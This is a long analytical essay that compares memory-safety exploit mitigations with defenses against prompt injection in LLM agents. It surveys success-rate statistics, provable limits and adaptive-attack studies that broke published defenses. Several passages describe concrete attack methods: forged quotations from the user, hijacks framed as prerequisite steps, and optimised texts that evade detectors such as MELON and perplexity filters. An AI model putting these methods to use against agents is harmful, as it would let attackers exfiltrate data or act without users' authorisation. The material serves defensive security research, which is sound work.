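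### What happened to the flaws

*Mitigating Memory-Safety Vulnerabilities*, a chapter of the textbook for Berkeley's CS 161, points out that combining mitigations can force an attacker to find several vulnerabilities instead of one, such as both an overflow and a leak to defeat ASLR. Pant and colleagues judge that the combination made exploitation substantially more expensive, though it took about three decades to develop.

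But programmers kept writing new flaws. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) describes a "stubbornly high plateau" of memory-safety vulnerabilities, which began to fall when the company moved new code to memory-safe languages. A language such as Rust normally prevents a program from reading or writing outside a buffer, so a forgotten check no longer lets an attacker take control. When StackGuard came out, a C compiler already offered similar protection by checking every array access. Cowan and colleagues acknowledged that it was strictly more secure than StackGuard, but it was much slower.

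The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 (ThreatDown) and to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), Google's most recent annual account, reports that the share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

Vander Stoep also estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 0.2 for Rust. The Rust figure is based on one vulnerability in about 5 million lines, and people have had less time to find flaws in newer code. But at the C and C++ rate, those 5 million lines would contain about 5,000 vulnerabilities, so these limitations are unlikely to explain the difference.

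Android still has many other vulnerabilities. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports a critical flaw that let attackers run code remotely without any action by the user. The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026) counts 85 more fixes in December, including two for flaws of the same kind. These totals cover every type of flaw, so they don't show whether the memory-safety share is still falling.

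*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) draws a pessimistic lesson for AI, arguing that decades of research on securing C and C++ had "little success" and that the best solution was to change languages or formally verify the code. This is fair if success means ending the problem, but it understates the value of mitigations that made attackers find a second flaw before they could use the first.

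Mitigations remained useful after the change of language. The one Rust flaw, which Google caught before release, was a buffer overflow in an image library, in a section where the programmer had turned off some of the language's checks. Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible pages, and an overflow into one causes a crash. Vander Stoep calls the older layers of protection essential, but says they gave "insufficient assurance" at a high cost. He also argues that attackers can chain flaws to get past mitigations, so removing most of the flaws makes the mitigations more effective.

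### Does the analogy fit a trained model?

Microsoft applies this history to prompt injection by comparing exploit mitigations to limits on what a successful injection can do. In its comparison, the injection is the bug, and a measure such as blocking image links that leak data keeps the bug from becoming an exploit. Cisco, a network and security vendor, applies similar reasoning to the model itself, saying that defenses at that level "raise the cost of attack but cannot eliminate it".

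Pant and colleagues compare canaries and ASLR to classifiers and filters meant to detect attacks, and non-executable memory to a model built to keep instructions and data apart. They leave the equivalent of a memory-safe language as an open problem. They offer the analogy as an explanation, separate from their formal argument.

The formal argument is that no defense inside a standard model can guarantee perfect prevention. Part of it concerns how accurately trusted and untrusted text can be told apart from the model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Pant and colleagues argue that TV is always below 1, so the error is always above zero, though it could be tiny. ASLR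 can't guarantee perfect prevention either, but people accept the remaining risk at 40 bits of randomness, so the result doesn't settle whether a trained model could be good enough.

The more serious problem with the analogy is that a trained model's resistance doesn't come from a secret like the one behind the probability 2⁻ⁿ. The computer draws that secret afresh when the program starts, so an attacker who has studied the program for years still has to guess it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) makes a similar distinction about defenses that mark off untrusted text in the prompt, which it says rely on "learned compliance rather than structural isolation".

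A model's attack success rate (ASR) is therefore only a measurement, and a better attack can suddenly raise it. An engineer can halve an attacker's chance of guessing an address under ASLR by adding one bit of entropy, but nobody knows a comparable way to halve a model's ASR. ASLR's protection can also be miscalculated, as when the 40 bits that seemed to protect PaX turned out to be 16, but that calculation at least rested on an assumption that somebody could state and check.

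Failed attacks on a model are also harder to notice. A wrong guess at an address usually causes a crash, but an email assistant that ignores a hostile message still writes its summary as usual, and the user may never learn of the attempt. An attacker can also practice on their own account, where the victim can't notice. Attacking a model is harder in one respect, because the Apache attacker could tell from the connection whether each guess was right, while someone who emails a stranger's assistant may get no response.

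Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Address Space Layout Randomization*, present ASLR as a remedy for a lack of diversity. The Slammer worm infected 75,000 database servers with the same code because the addresses it needed were the same on every machine. All users of a given model similarly share its weights, the numbers that training produces, so an injection that works on one person's assistant may work on millions, although the user's request and the other text in the sequence also affect the result. Shared weights also help the defender, since a company that retrains its model can protect all its users at once.

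The security company Sophos has tried to give models some of the diversity that ASLR gives programs. Its method, "LLM salting", slightly alters a copy of a model by rotating one direction in its internal representations. In tests on two small open models, LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, jailbreaks developed on the original largely stopped working on the altered copies, which still handled harmless prompts well. The tests used jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, and the result doesn't show that a salted model would resist an attacker who could experiment on the salted copy.

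The biggest difference may be how many attackers the mitigation has to stop. ASLR matters only after an attacker has found a flaw such as an overflow, and many programs have no known flaw at any given time. Shacham and colleagues had to add one to Apache because the then-current version had none that anyone knew of. An attacker targeting an email assistant doesn't need to find such a flaw, because the assistant's job includes reading text from strangers. If the developer relies on training alone, the model has to resist attacks from anyone who knows the user's email address.

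## What a success rate means when an attacker chooses the attack

Willison considers a defense that stops 99% of attacks a failure, though a developer who relies on training may never be able to offer more than a figure like that. His reasoning starts from SQL injection, the attack that gave prompt injection its name.

### The case for demanding 100%

Suppose a shop's website finds a customer's orders by pasting whatever the customer types into a database command:

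`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Alice'`

An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` where the name should go. The first quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest becomes part of the command. The condition is now true for every order, so the database returns all of them.

A parameterized query prevents this. As Atomic Object's *Your AI "Guardrails" Are Just Suggestions* explains, the programmer leaves a placeholder in the command and passes the data separately:

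`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command without the customer's text, so no choice of characters in that text would help the attacker. If the text is `x' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for a customer with literally that name and finds none.

Willison argues that parameterized queries, used correctly, stop SQL injection 100% of the time. If a programmer forgets to use one and somebody reports it, the programmer can fix the mistake and get back to 100%. If the protection were only 99% effective, he argues, no online activity that involves a database would be safe. Willison (2022) first made a version of this argument in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*.

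The 100% figure applies to the mechanism itself, which programmers don't always use. Atomic Object says SQL injection is still quite common, although David C says it is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. But a programmer who finds an unprotected query knows exactly what to change, whereas a developer who trains a model on a successful prompt injection still won't know how many similar attacks work.

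The usual reply is that no security measure is perfect, so 99% is worth having. The Economist made a similar argument in 2025, comparing AI developers with Victorian engineers, who built in extra strength because they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, mostly agreed about engineering with unreliable parts but rejected the approach for security, because an attacker will look for the 1% that works. Victorian engineers didn't face this problem, since the traffic on a bridge isn't aimed at its weakest girder.

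Cryptography is a better example to support this reply. Someone who guesses a random 128-bit key has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of being right, or about 3 in 10³⁹. An attacker who tried a trillion keys a second for a billion years would have roughly a one in ten billion chance of finding it. People accept that risk even though it isn't zero.

So Willison can't object to every defense that might fail. The difference is that the cryptographer derives the number from assumptions: the key is random, the attacker knows nothing about it, and no method of attack beats guessing. The last assumption could turn out to be false for a particular cipher, but people can state it and try to refute it. While the assumptions hold, the number covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A measured success rate of 1% has no such derivation. Somebody tried a set of attacks and 1% of them worked. (ASLR's odds, when nothing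 leaks, are more like the cryptographer's.)

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

Even at face value, 1% is worse than it sounds, because an attacker can send more than one email. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

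1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At *p* = 1%, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

When *p* is small, training that cuts it by a factor of ten means the attacker must send about ten times as many emails for the same chance of success. That helps a lot if each attempt is expensive or risks exposure, but much less if emails are free and the agent ignores failed attempts without reporting them.

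### Average rates and worst cases

The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for every attempt, but in real agents it varies with the wording of the hostile email, the user's request and the other text in the model's context.

Suppose an attacker can target each of two email assistants in 100 equally common situations. Assistant A has a 1% chance of obeying the attacker in every situation. Assistant B always obeys in one situation and never obeys in the other 99. Both have an average attack success rate (ASR) of 1%.

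If the attacker lands in a random situation and makes 100 attempts there, at least one attempt succeeds 63% of the time against A but only 1% of the time against B. However, an attacker who can find B's one bad situation will succeed on the first attempt, while searching for a bad situation doesn't help against A.

More generally, if an attacker makes *k* attempts in a situation picked at random, applying the formula to the average rate gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one succeeds. This is because (1 − *p*)ᵏ is a convex function of *p*, so variation between situations can only raise the share that resist every attempt. An attacker who chooses the situation gets the highest *p*, which can't be worked out from the average rate.

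How much the attacker can choose depends on what makes B fail. If a particular wording does, the attacker can search for it, perhaps by testing on their own account. If B fails only when the user makes an unusual request, the attacker has to wait for that request or write to many users. Sending one email to each of 10,000 users would hijack the assistant for about 100 of them, whichever of the two assistants they use.

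A test of an older model showed the effects of both repetition and choice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used AgentDojo to attack agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, reports results for five attacker goals. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to email out the user's five largest files, delete them and demand a ransom.

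The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, all 25 would fail less than once in a billion times, and the rate would be practically 100%. The attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time in some cases and succeeded easily in others. The average also combined goals with very different consequences, which matters to anyone estimating expected losses.

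Better attacks raised the success rate more than extra attempts did. In AgentDojo's simulated office, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the user tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

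Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found an even bigger jump with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an email assistant. In each of their 150 scenarios, the user asked only for something like a summary, and an incoming email falsely claimed that the assistant was authorized to reply. With fixed emails, the assistant sent an unauthorized message in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had the same model act as the attacker. It was given the assistant's standing instructions and up to 45 attempts per scenario to rewrite the emails in response to feedback, and it succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

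By the formula, 45 independent attempts at 0.67% would have produced at least one success only 26% of the time. The attacking model's first email alone worked in 61.4% of cases, so most of the increase came from better emails rather than more attempts. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user. An unwanted reply is a mild harm, but a developer who had seen only the 0.67% would have badly underestimated how easily this assistant could be attacked.

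### What zero successes can show

Sometimes every attack in a test fails. The true rate may still be above zero, and there is a standard way to calculate how high it could plausibly be. If each of *n* independent trials succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

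The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If *p* were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one success.

After 300 failed attacks, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1%, so the tester can't rule out a rate that would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Showing by testing alone that the rate is below 2⁻¹²⁸ would take about 10³⁹ trials.

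The bound applies only to the kind of attack the tester sampled. Suppose an assistant always obeys an email that contains a forged quotation from its user, and the test set contains no such emails. The tester could run a million trials and report a bound of 0.0003%, but the assistant would still fail on the first forged quotation. The rates that Anthropic and other developers publish also depend on which attacks they tried.

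Repeating the same few attacks creates a similar problem. If the 300 trials are ten emails run 30 times each, the tester has learned a lot about those emails but has sampled only ten wordings. With *n* = 10, the exact bound is 26%.

Adaptive testers don't sample attacks at random, since they keep changing the attack to make it work. If a skilled team attacks an agent for a month without success, that is better evidence of robustness than 300 failed attacks using stock emails, but no formula converts it into a value of *p*.

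### A probabilistic defense with a proof

For image classifiers, researchers do have a probabilistic defense that covers attacks nobody has tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. It is called *randomized smoothing*, and it works like this:

1. The defender makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
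2. The classifier labels each noisy copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.
3. From the votes, the defender calculates a lower confidence bound, *p*_A, on the chance that a noisy copy gets that label.
4. If *p*_A is above ½, no change to the image smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A) can alter the answer.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and *p*_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. In a 224 by 224 color image with values from 0 to 1, the attacker could shift every value by almost 0.003 without changing the answer.

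The proof works because noisy copies of two similar images look much alike. If a classifier gives one label to nearly all noisy copies of the original, it can't give another label to most noisy copies of a slightly altered image. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that the exact limit comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

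The guarantee is probabilistic because *p*_A comes from a sample, so there is a small chance, say 0.1%, that the estimate is too high. But the defender samples noise from a known distribution, which the attacker can't influence. The 3/*n* bound, by contrast, depends on a sample of attacks, and the attacker can use an attack outside that sample.

This doesn't carry over easily to text. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so you can't add 0.3 to a word. Researchers instead randomly replace or mask tokens. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) describes guarantees of this type that hold whichever tokens the attacker changes, as long as the changes stay within an edit budget, such as a maximum number of tokens.

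Edit budgets are a poor fit for prompt injection. If the defender masks each token with probability β and the attacker changes *d* tokens, the mask hides every changed token with probability βᵈ. The attack then has no effect, so the attacker can shift the chance of any answer by at most 1 − βᵈ. At β = 0.9, the assistant sees only one word in ten, which is too few to summarize the mail. With that much masking and *d* = 5, the limit is 41 percentage points, so an answer that won more than 91% of the votes is safe. At *d* = 60, roughly a short paragraph, the limit is 99.8 points and this calculation guarantees nothing.

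The attacker in these proofs edits a text that somebody else wrote, but an attacker who emails an assistant writes the whole message and can make it any length. The proofs also usually concern a single label, such as a detector's verdict, whereas an agent produces a long series of tool requests.

Computation is another obstacle, because smoothing runs the model many times for one answer. *CluCERT* (2025) criticizes earlier text methods for this. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that read images and text, but certifies only the image. It acknowledges that its guarantees cover certain kinds of change and can't capture every attack strategy.

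### Can anyone guarantee that a model separates instructions from data?

Several theoretical results from 2025 and 2026 set limits on what a defense can guarantee, but each limit depends on assumptions that are easy to miss in a summary.

Pant and colleagues show that a model can't always recover where a text came from. They also say that a secure model should make the same decisions about refusals and tool calls for any two untrusted texts that mean the same thing, such as a sentence and an encoded version of it. Developers can train on only some of a text's unlimited variants, so good behavior in training doesn't guarantee good behavior on the rest. They conclude that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that processes instructions and data together and relies on training to treat them differently.

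Their argument supports a weaker conclusion. The proof goes from the claim that nothing guarantees the right decision on an unseen variant to the claim that the model gets it wrong. This doesn't follow, because a model might generalize correctly to texts it has never seen. The theorem is a good reason not to promise perfection, but it doesn't show that any particular model can be successfully attacked.

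The theorem also doesn't cover external policy engines or models that separate instructions from data by construction. Pant and colleagues give the example of ASIDE, which from the first layer on represents instruction tokens differently from data tokens. An attacker can't forge that difference, but it doesn't guarantee safety on its own because the rest of the model still has to learn to respect it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that researchers still need a precise definition of separation, and that current definitions typically can't be provably enforced.

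*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers software that rewrites a prompt before the model reads it. The paper proves that such software can't at once give similar rewrites to similar prompts, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every result safe. Suppose prompts lie along a line with a danger score that rises smoothly, and any score below 0.5 is safe. The software must leave prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. If it also treats similar prompts similarly, it must leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, so that result is unsafe.

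The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem, but a prompt exactly on the threshold is not a serious failure. For clearly dangerous prompts to get through, the danger score must rise faster than the software can lower it. The result doesn't cover training, changes to the model's architecture or filters that reject a prompt outright, so it has little bearing on the choice between training and system rules.

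*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes a different limit, which applies to detectors. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in one. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and obey, but a much faster filter can't tell it from an innocent prompt.

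Ball and colleagues designed the model in their proof to behave this way and admit that it may seem contrived. The proof shows that some possible models defeat every fast filter, which is a warning about detectors but not evidence that today's commercial models do the same. Their conclusion that safety can't come from filters outside the model seems to support training, but their result about filtering outputs concerns cases where it is hard to tell whether an output is harmful. It doesn't apply to rules such as checking an address against the user's contacts, because that check is easy.

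A theorem by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian applies to both rules and models. Suppose a true email saying that the user's accountant has a new address looks identical to a false one, even after every check the agent can make. If the agent acts on such an email with probability *p*, it wrongly acts on the false one with probability *p* and wrongly ignores the true one with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more.

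The theorem assumes that such a pair of situations exists, and doesn't show that any given deployment has one. A phone call to the accountant would tell these two apart. Without some extra check, moving the decision from the model to a monitor wouldn't help, because the monitor also lacks the information to determine which notice is true.

A useful agent has to act on what strangers write, so a realistic guarantee must allow them some influence. Classical integrity forbids untrusted input from affecting trusted output, so an agent that pays the amount on an invoice violates it. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and reads the invoice as data, but never obeys instructions in it. Roughly, the agent passes if attackers can't make it do anything they couldn't also make the reference agent do.

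If the agent follows an instruction in the invoice to pay Mallory an extra £1,000, it fails, because no invoice makes the reference pay twice. If it follows an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, it can still pass, because an invoice that named Mallory as the payee would have had the same effect. Dongol's computer-checked proofs assume that the agent fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted and that a trusted monitor checks its requests. The guarantee therefore comes from the system around the model, but somebody still has to notice that the invoice is fraudulent.

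*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes two claims about the same system, one proved and one measured. In that system, ordinary code uses only trusted inputs to decide which operation to run and whether to take any outside action. Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text can't change either decision, assuming that the code is sound and labels the source of each input correctly.

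Untrusted text can still distort the system's written answers, and Shkolnikov measures resistance to this but doesn't prove it. Adding prompting steps that reduce untrusted text to plain facts and mark its source raised the share of attacks that the open model Gemma 4 26B resisted from 27% to 94% on a fixed test set. The figure was 87% against adaptive attacks. The proof about the system's actions still held because it didn't depend on which attacks anyone had tried.

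## Experiments in which adaptive attackers defeated published defenses

The laboratory evidence cited most often against relying on the model comes from experiments that retest published defenses. Researchers take a defense that stopped nearly every attack in its designers' own tests and attack it with a method adapted to that defense. The attack success rate is usually much higher than in the original tests. Defenses for image classifiers failed in the same way years earlier.

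### The precedent in image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find one by following the classifier's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make an error more likely.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to attackers, for example by adding an image-processing step that has no derivative. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but the usual attack could no longer find them. The researchers kept the processing step when they ran the classifier but calculated the gradient as if the step did nothing. With this and similar methods, they beat six defenses completely and one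 partly.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen recent defenses, even though nearly all designers were by then testing their defenses against adaptive attacks. No single attack would have defeated all thirteen, and designers had often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

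One approach survived the 2018 tests, a form of adversarial training that generates new attacks against the model throughout training. Athalye and colleagues could not refute its designers' claims, but those claims were modest, since the classifier got only 47% of a standard set of small images right under attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training remains empirically robust. However, it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack. People who favor training can therefore cite this history too, but only in support of a partial defense.

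### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same thing to language models. The team included Tramèr and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose twelve defenses from four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds wording that a program has optimized to prevent harmful answers.
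- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that scan text for attacks.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that an injection should disturb.

Of the twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, including 2% on AgentDojo for Meta-SecAlign.

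Every attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored them against the defended system, and revised the best ones. The team did this in four ways. The gradient method, which they used only on RPO, swaps individual tokens. In the reinforcement-learning method, an attacking model makes five attempts at each case and receives the response and a score after each one. Training then adjusts the model's weights to favor the kinds of attempts that scored well. In the search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, another model grades the results from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best ones, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth method used human attackers, recruited through a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

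### The results

Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against the two jailbreak defenses, 98% of the time on RPO and 100% on Circuit Breakers. These results provide little direct evidence about prompt injection.

The team tested eight of the injection defenses on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The table gives the results for seven of these defenses, all of which can be added to any model. The static attack comes with the benchmark, and the search figures are ASR@k with *k* up to 800.

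| Defense added | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
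| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The prompting defenses barely protected Gemini. Attackers often presented their task as a step the agent had to complete before it could carry out the user's request, and repeating the request doesn't help against that.

PIGuard resisted the attacks best of the filters, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Many of the texts that got past the filters looked like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block a lot of real mail.

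MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool calls. The search reached a 76% success rate against MELON on the open model Llama 3.3 70B when the attacking model had no description of the defense. With a description, the attacking model found texts that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

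The attack success rate against the eighth defense, a trained model called Meta-SecAlign, rose from 5% with the static attack to 96% with the search. The tests of the remaining two injection defenses, StruQ and Data Sentinel, did not involve agents. Reinforcement learning beat StruQ in every case, but the attack only had to make the model print a set phrase. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, switching the model from one text-classification task to another.

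The search rarely needed its full budget of 800 queries. When it succeeded against Gemini, the median number of queries was between 13 and 46, depending on the defense. Against GPT-5 Mini, it was between 38 and 110. GPT-5 Mini was clearly harder to attack, and Spotlighting and PIGuard seem to have made it harder still. Nasr and colleagues believe the search would have beaten it as well with a bigger budget, but they didn't test this.

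At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Single submissions seldom worked on the stronger models, though. Against GPT-5 Mini, between 0.2% and 1.4% succeeded, depending on the challenge and settings. Even that range may overstate the attackers' success rate, because the scoring encouraged people to resubmit shorter versions of texts that had already worked.

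### An earlier test on small agents

Seven months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defenses on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, with 100 test cases. With full access to the models' weights, they used gradients to build a string of tokens that, when placed beside the injected instruction, made the model more likely to call the attacker's tool. The attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense.

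One of the eight was a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught 65% of the strings from the ordinary gradient attack, which look like gibberish. The researchers adapted by switching to a method that produces readable strings. The filter then caught about 1%, and the attack's success rate on Vicuna rose from 24% to 76%.

Only one of the eight defenses retrained the agent's model, and that defense was weak. It cut the success rate of static attacks on Vicuna from 56% to 12%, but it trained the model only on attacks that had already failed, not on those that had succeeded.

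### A public contest against an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which attackers had less information. Each participant wrote an email meant to make a simulated assistant send a message of the attacker's choosing when the user made an ordinary request, such as for a summary of recent mail. At the hardest level, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email. Participants knew which defenses were running and learned which stages of their attack had worked, but they couldn't see what the assistant wrote.

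Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, 370,724 of them in the first phase. Fewer than 1% of the first-phase submissions succeeded fully, meaning the assistant retrieved the email, no detector flagged it, and the model called the right tool with the right arguments. Evading the detectors seems to have made an email less likely to trigger the tool call. About 19% of flagged emails triggered it, compared with 4% of unflagged ones.

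The defenses look weaker when success is counted by team. At the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, 60% of the teams that tried beat Microsoft's text classifier, 32% beat a language model that looked for injections, and 17% beat all the defenses at once. Successful teams averaged 89 failed submissions before first beating the text classifier and about 506 before first beating the language-model judge.

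For the second phase, the organizers strengthened the defenses and blocked close copies of earlier attacks, and nobody then beat GPT-4o-mini with the full set of defenses. Every layer of that set was probabilistic, so the result is a counterexample to the idea that determined attackers always get through probabilistic defenses, at least when they are competing for prize money over five weeks. Nasr and colleagues had found that combining detectors didn't stop their attacks, but their attackers saw much more of what the system was doing.

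The organizers later replayed attacks from the contest on models it had not included. Meta-SecAlign made the unauthorized tool call 32% of the time, GPT-5 mini 47% and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort 23%. On earlier agent benchmarks, GPT-5's rate had been at most 0.2%.

### Why fixed attacks make defenses look strong

A benchmark's attack texts are public and often few, so a detector can score well by learning their typical phrases, and a designer can keep adjusting a defense until it blocks them. In the contest, attacks could look like ordinary business mail, and the two versions of the text classifier caught only 60% and 68% of the first-phase emails that had triggered the tool.

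The underlying model may also have already learned to resist well-known attack texts. The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so any defense tested on that model would have shown a 0% attack success rate. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the same attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5.

Even an adaptive attack can make a defense look robust if the attack is weak. *PISmith* (2026) compares several adaptive attacks on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. Methods that search for better wording succeeded 11% to 21% of the time on average, which might have suggested decent robustness. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 87% of the time with one attempt and always within ten. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a newer trained defense, reports that the same attack made no progress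 in most of its tests. The paper does not count this as robustness, because the attack may have failed to get started, and it limits its claims to static attacks.

The gap between static and adaptive results is also easy to exaggerate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenses on the small model Qwen3-4B and recorded the success rate of the most effective attack on each. These rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But the paper measured the static rate on 420 cases and the adaptive rate on 40 chosen for being vulnerable, so some of the difference may come from the choice of cases.

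### How far the results carry

The attackers in these experiments had advantages that a stranger sending an email usually lacks. Zhan and colleagues had the model's weights. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search received each detector's confidence score, and contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls live. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how expensive it is to break, and they argue that a defense that falls to a day of computing on a cluster shouldn't count as secure. That is the right standard for a guarantee, but a company deciding whether to deploy an assistant also needs to know what an attack would cost, which these experiments don't measure very well.

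Ma and colleagues tested a more realistic attacker, who doesn't know the user's request or the defense, is told only whether each attack succeeded, and has six rounds to rewrite the attack. On GPT-4o-mini, this attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate reached only 4.6%. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded 17% of the time when users had spelled out exactly what they wanted, and 54% of the time when users told the agent to do whatever some document asked.

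Of the ten injection defenses tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*, only StruQ and Meta-SecAlign relied on training the agent's model. Nasr and colleagues limit their conclusion to training on a fixed set of attacks, which they say doesn't generalize. They add that in computer vision, only training against freshly optimized attacks gave meaningful robustness. Chen and colleagues attribute Meta-SecAlign's failure to its training objective and the attacks used in training, both of which a developer can change.

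At least one trained defense has since done much better. He et al. trained two small models on a deliberately varied set of generated attacks to check each action against the user's request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time. The result is modest, since there were only 40 test cases per model and a seventh attack might work, but it is evidence against the view that every trained defense collapses under adaptive attack.

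Some of the more sweeping claims rest on assumptions. Aljumaily and colleagues cite both papers as grounds for distrusting the model. In their simulation, a persistent attacker beat every set of model-based guardrails 100% of the time, but the simulation assumed that guardrails weaken with repeated attempts. When they tested real models, though only with static attacks, the larger one didn't fit that assumption.

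Nasr and colleagues also did not compare training with architecture. They left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, because attacks on these designs were certain to fail in most of the scenarios they chose. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce utility. The detectors they broke were system-level defenses, but the protection these provide is probabilistic.

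## Experiments in which adversarial training reduced attack success

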